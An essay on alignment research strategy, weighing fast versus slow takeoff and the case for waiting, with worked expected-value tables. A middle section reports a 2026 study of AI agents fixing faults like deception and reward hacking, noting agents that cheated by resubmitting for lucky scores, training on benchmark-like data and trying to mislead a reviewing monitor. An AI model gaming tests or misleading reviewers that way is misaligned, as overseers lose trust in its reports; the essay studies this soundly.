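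This case for theory doesn't assume a fast takeoff, but the theory's value is uncertain because developers now train large neural networks without writing a theory of decisions into them. We may therefore learn little about what those networks do from a theorem about ideal agents. The researchers who wrote the agenda accepted that early work might turn out to be irrelevant, and that some of it might help people build capable AI in general, but they thought making no preparations was a much larger risk.

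Experiments on current models, by contrast, let researchers test an idea this month on a system people use, but the result may not apply if the first dangerous AI works differently. A long takeoff reduces this problem because researchers can repeat the experiment on each generation of models. Outsiders also face more competition from companies here, so they should probably avoid working on faults that already annoy paying customers.

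### Human values, and Sarma's case for a fast takeoff

Soares and Fallenstein give the example of an AI asked to cure cancer. It might steal resources and kidnap test subjects because nobody told it not to. People can't write down every such exception, so the system has to learn what they value. That is also difficult, because a system that has seen many happy people labeled "good" might conclude that it should build simple machines that imitate happiness. It would need to notice what its examples leave unclear and ask people what they meant.

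Learning values in this way reduces the need for forecasts, since designers don't have to list the right action for every future situation. Some need may remain because, as Sarma (2017) points out in *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, whether people's wishes conflict depends on what is available. Two people who each want an apple may conflict if there is only one apple, but not if there are two. Sarma concludes that an adequate analysis has to consider the total resources the AI systems will control. Nobody knows what that total would be after a singularity, but a method for dividing whatever exists doesn't need the number in advance, just as a will can leave each child a third of an estate of unknown size.

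Sarma also claims that a takeoff within minutes, hours or days should disrupt society less than one over months or years, if designers have given the first self-improving systems the right values and those values stay stable. Takeoff speed is how quickly AI becomes more intelligent, and the world around it need not change at the same rate. A far more intelligent system would introduce changes with more skill and insight, and a faster takeoff would shorten the time people depend on systems that have good values but make mistakes.

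This is plausible if the design is correct, but a fast takeoff also makes a correct design harder to achieve. Suppose a correct design leads to an outcome worth 1 after a fast takeoff and 0.9 after a slow one, and a faulty design leads to 0 in both cases. If designers have a 30 percent chance of getting the design right before a fast takeoff and a 60 percent chance with the extra time, the expected values are 0.30 and 0.54. The fast takeoff is better only if the chance of a correct design is more than nine tenths of what it would be with a slow one. Sarma also says that a slow takeoff may give people opportunities to intervene if the first systems are flawed. His argument is therefore a good reason to do alignment research before a fast takeoff, but it gives little reason to want a fast takeoff.

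### AI systems that do alignment research

Soares and Fallenstein expected people to eventually hand some AI research over to AI, and by 2026 this had begun in alignment research. In a 2026 study described on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, AI agents outperformed human researchers at finding ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision.

In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner ran a broader test, which they describe in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). They had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten faults, one at a time, in small open models. The faults included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief), obeying disguised harmful requests, and reward hacking (exploiting a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants).

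For each fault, four agents first surveyed the research literature. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, repeating these steps:

1. An agent read the survey and the other agents' results, and chose a method.
2. It wrote a short paper describing the method before seeing any results.
3. A monitor, also based on Claude Opus 4.8, read the code and rejected methods that used test data or copied behavior from a stronger model.
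4. The agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.
5. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks, and the agent posted the result for the others.

The researchers scored each method on each benchmark by how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result it closed. They combined these scores with a geometric mean, so uneven progress lowered the overall score. A method that closes 80, 80 and 5 percent of the gap on three benchmarks has an ordinary average of 55 percent but a geometric mean of only about 32 percent. They also rejected any method that clearly made the model worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

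Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the best methods closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap, depending on the fault. For all ten faults, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers chose for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and nearly all of them reduced the fault in longer simulated conversations. When agents worked toward only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over.

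Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety to propose methods, giving each up to eight hours. Their 30 proposals covered seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On three of the seven, no human proposal both passed the ability check and scored above zero. Five agents working for 6.4 hours at about $4 an hour each cost $128, plus computing for training, while eight hours of a human researcher's time cost $1,200.

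This comparison favors the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The agents could learn from each result, and their score is the best of about 150 attempts. The human researchers had one attempt each and never saw how it performed. Anthropic reports in its summary that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap on deception while people closed 20 percent, but the human figure is an average across proposals. The agents beat the best human proposal by 20 percent.

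The agents mostly refined published ideas. On sycophancy, 98 percent of their methods trained the model on its own better answers, an approach that builds on earlier research. Giving the agents a human researcher's idea as a starting point made no clear difference over 30 runs, so this kind of guidance may not help much with such problems.

In a more ambitious test, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours, its best method, which used about 2,400 training examples, closed 65 percent of the gap, compared with 72 percent for the released model. This is weaker evidence than the tests on unseen benchmarks, because the agent was trying to improve scores on the same kind of simulated audit that produced the final score. The result also covers only the ten faults.

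### What the agents can't yet do

An earlier version of the study was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The new title is more accurate, because the agents can only work on faults that somebody has already described and learned to measure. If a new fault appears only in more capable systems, the agents have no score to improve. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the improvements last through extensive further training on other tasks.

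Slow experiments are another limit. An agent can try many ideas if each takes 30 minutes to train. But some faults may show up only when an AI works on its own for days, and researchers may need many such trials to see them. If one experiment takes two weeks, a four-month takeoff leaves time for only about eight in a row. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment could therefore improve more slowly than general ability, for which feedback is easier to get.

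People also have to trust the agents. The researchers found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same method to try for a lucky score, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten, agents used training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight, they tried to mislead the reviewer (some attempts involved more than one kind of cheating). None of these became a reported method. But the agents made little effort to hide their cheating, and a monitor based on the same model might miss more careful attempts.

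Soares and Fallenstein argued that nobody can safely delegate the problem of deceptive AI to an AI that has reasons to deceive people. The 2026 results don't refute this, because fixed benchmarks, some hidden from the agents, determined whether a method worked. The results suggest a division of labor in which people find new faults and build tests for them while agents search for remedies. This would make a new test more valuable than it was when human researchers had to do all the subsequent work.

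### The case for waiting

Robin Hanson has argued that most of this work should wait. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in September 2019, he accepts that AI will deserve a fair amount of effort at some point, but he thinks people will understand the problem better later. Until there is more to work with, they could save the resources or use them for something else. He also thinks people usually anticipate problems successfully when they have a concrete design.

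He asks listeners to imagine telling people in the year 1000 to prevent nuclear war or social media addiction. They would not have known what to study, and founding a field to study either problem would have been absurd. A field is worth building only if building it will take roughly as long as the time left before people need it.

Hanson makes an exception for foom. If AI could become uncontrollable suddenly, at a time nobody can predict, people would have to prepare early. For example, an event that is two centuries away on average but equally likely in any year has a half-percent chance of happening next year, which he considers high enough to justify doing something. He thought this scenario unlikely because innovation mostly consists of many small steps, and he expected human-level AI to take at least a century.

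The philosopher Toby Ord gave a more mixed answer in his 2014 paper *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, which uses the term "nearsightedness" for the difficulty of seeing distant problems clearly. Someone might spend ten years on the wrong risk, or on something other researchers would have done anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done then was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later. He also noted that invested money might buy twice as much work after two or three decades. If both figures are right, a donor who waits could get 20 times as much value from the same money.

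But Ord also gives reasons to start early. Changing direction helps more the sooner people do it. Skills are useful for longer if people learn them early, and an hour spent recruiting others might lead to a hundred hours of later work. He therefore recommended spending the following decade mainly on choosing priorities and building the field, and leaving more of the direct research for later. That decade ended in 2024, so by his schedule people should now be doing more direct research.

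### Replies to the case for waiting

Some research takes many steps that each depend on the last. If a theory needs ten steps of two years each, it takes twenty years however many people work on it. A government that got ten years' warning and hired ten thousand researchers would still finish ten years late. Ord gives this reason too, but he was least sure of it, since the business examples he found involved delays of only a couple of years. Hanson thinks total effort matters more than time. He is probably right about running many similar experiments, but less so about conceptual work, since fifty physicists could not have discovered general relativity fifty times as fast as Einstein.

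Talent is also harder to save than money. A donor can invest $1 million now and have $2 million to spend later, but delaying a researcher's work doesn't produce more researchers. If the field is later short of skilled people, extra money may not help much. It could therefore be a mistake to put off training researchers until the danger is obvious, even if it's reasonable to hold the money until then.

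The automated researchers of 2026 weaken this reply. A donor who can rent an agent for $4 an hour can turn savings into research without training anyone, at least when the results are easy to measure. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* similarly suggests that funders should pay more attention to AI arriving around 2035, when there may be more ways to spend large sums well, while experienced researchers who can start immediately should concentrate on AI arriving soon. Hanson's argument may thus hold for a foundation with a billion dollars but not for someone who already knows how to find hidden faults in a model.

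Nick Bostrom also thought better solutions would make most early preparations for a slow takeoff obsolete. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014) replies that some fundamental results last. Computer scientists proved limits on important algorithms decades ago, and those limits will hold however good computers become. Early ideas can also shape how society responds later, as images from *The Terminator* still shape public discussion of AI.

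A sudden takeoff would come without warning, so resources saved for it would be useless. This is the only reply Hanson accepts in principle, and its strength depends on how likely such a takeoff is.

### Whether waiting still makes sense

Hanson's comparison with the year 1000 is much less convincing now than it was in 2019. Researchers have systems that deceive users, cheat on tests and break into other companies' computers, and they can measure whether a change in training makes this less common. Hanson wanted people to wait for concrete designs, but researchers no longer need to wait to experiment on current models. Companies already use these systems, so this holds even if he is right that human-level AI is still a century away.

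His argument still has some force against work that needs better tools. If the cost of a study halves every six months because agents keep improving, then in two years the same budget will pay for 16 times as many studies. But the same improvements also bring dangerous systems closer, so a donor who waits for the best tools risks being too late. It makes sense to postpone work that agents will soon do cheaply, and to start now on what they will need, such as tests for faults that nobody can yet measure and reliable ways to check the agents' work.

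### A worked example

Suppose that one unit of research done now cuts the risk of catastrophe by 2 percentage points if takeoff is fast, meaning hours to months. If takeoff is slow, the same unit cuts it by only 0.1 points, because many others will work on the problem later. With a probability p of a fast takeoff, the expected cut in percentage points is

2p + 0.1(1 − p).

At p = 10 percent, the benefit is 0.2 + 0.09 = 0.29 points. More than two thirds of it comes from a fast takeoff, which will probably not happen. But if a fast takeoff is impossible, the research still cuts the risk by 0.1 points. To bring this down to zero, a critic has to show that others would solve the problem anyway, which is a claim about companies and governments, not about the speed of takeoff.

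The chance of a fast takeoff matters more for timing. Suppose a donor could save money instead of spending it now, and the saved money would do no good in a fast takeoff but three or ten times as much good in a slow one. The table shows the expected reduction in risk, in percentage points.

| Chance of a fast takeoff | Research now | Wait, if later work does 3 times as much | Wait, if later work does 10 times as much |
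|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.10 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| 5% | 0.195 | 0.285 | 0.95 |
| 10% | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.90 |
| 20% | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.80 |
| 40% | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.60 |

If later work does three times as much as work done now, the donor should act now when the chance of a fast takeoff is above about 9 percent. If it does ten times as much, as Ord thought plausible in 2014, the threshold is about 31 percent. The rough estimates given earlier for a very rapid acceleration range from 5 to 20 percent, which includes the lower threshold but is below the higher one. So a donor who agrees with Ord's old estimate should mostly wait, while one who thinks current models have made early research nearly as good as later research should act now.

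The other inputs also matter. If the research cuts risk by 0.5 points in a fast takeoff instead of 2, the expected cut at a 10 percent chance of a fast takeoff falls from 0.29 points to 0.14. The research might also help companies build more capable AI, and so slightly increase risk in a slow takeoff. If that increase is 0.05 points and the cut in a fast takeoff is still 2, the research reduces risk on average only if the chance of a fast takeoff is above about 2.4 percent.

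Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, made a similar calculation about when AI will arrive, using estimates from a few researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He compared AI arriving within 20 years with AI arriving in the 50 years after that. The median estimates made the early case only 0.22 times as likely as the later one. But they also made current work 1.5 times as relevant to it, and suggested that the later problem would receive ten times as much work in total. If each doubling of total work adds equally to the chance of success, an extra unit is worth less where others will do more. The early case then comes out ahead by

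0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3.

In a second model, where work done now attracts more work later, the later case was about one and a half times as valuable. The first model's result is also sensitive to its inputs. One of the researchers thought the later problem would receive only 1.4 times as much work, and using that figure reduces the result from 3.3 to about 0.46. Cotton-Barratt concluded that neither case was overwhelmingly more important, and that people might be investing too little in the early one.

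Neither calculation implies that everyone should work on the same case. Suppose a donor has three units to spend on fast or slow takeoffs, and the chance of a fast one is 10 percent. The first unit spent on the fast case is worth 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 points. If each further unit does half as much as the one before, the second is worth 0.1 and the third 0.05. Each unit spent on the slow case is worth 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so the donor should spend two units on the fast case and one on the slow. If the chance of a fast takeoff is 4 percent, the first unit is worth 0.08 on the fast case and 0.096 on the slow one, so the donor should start with the slow case.
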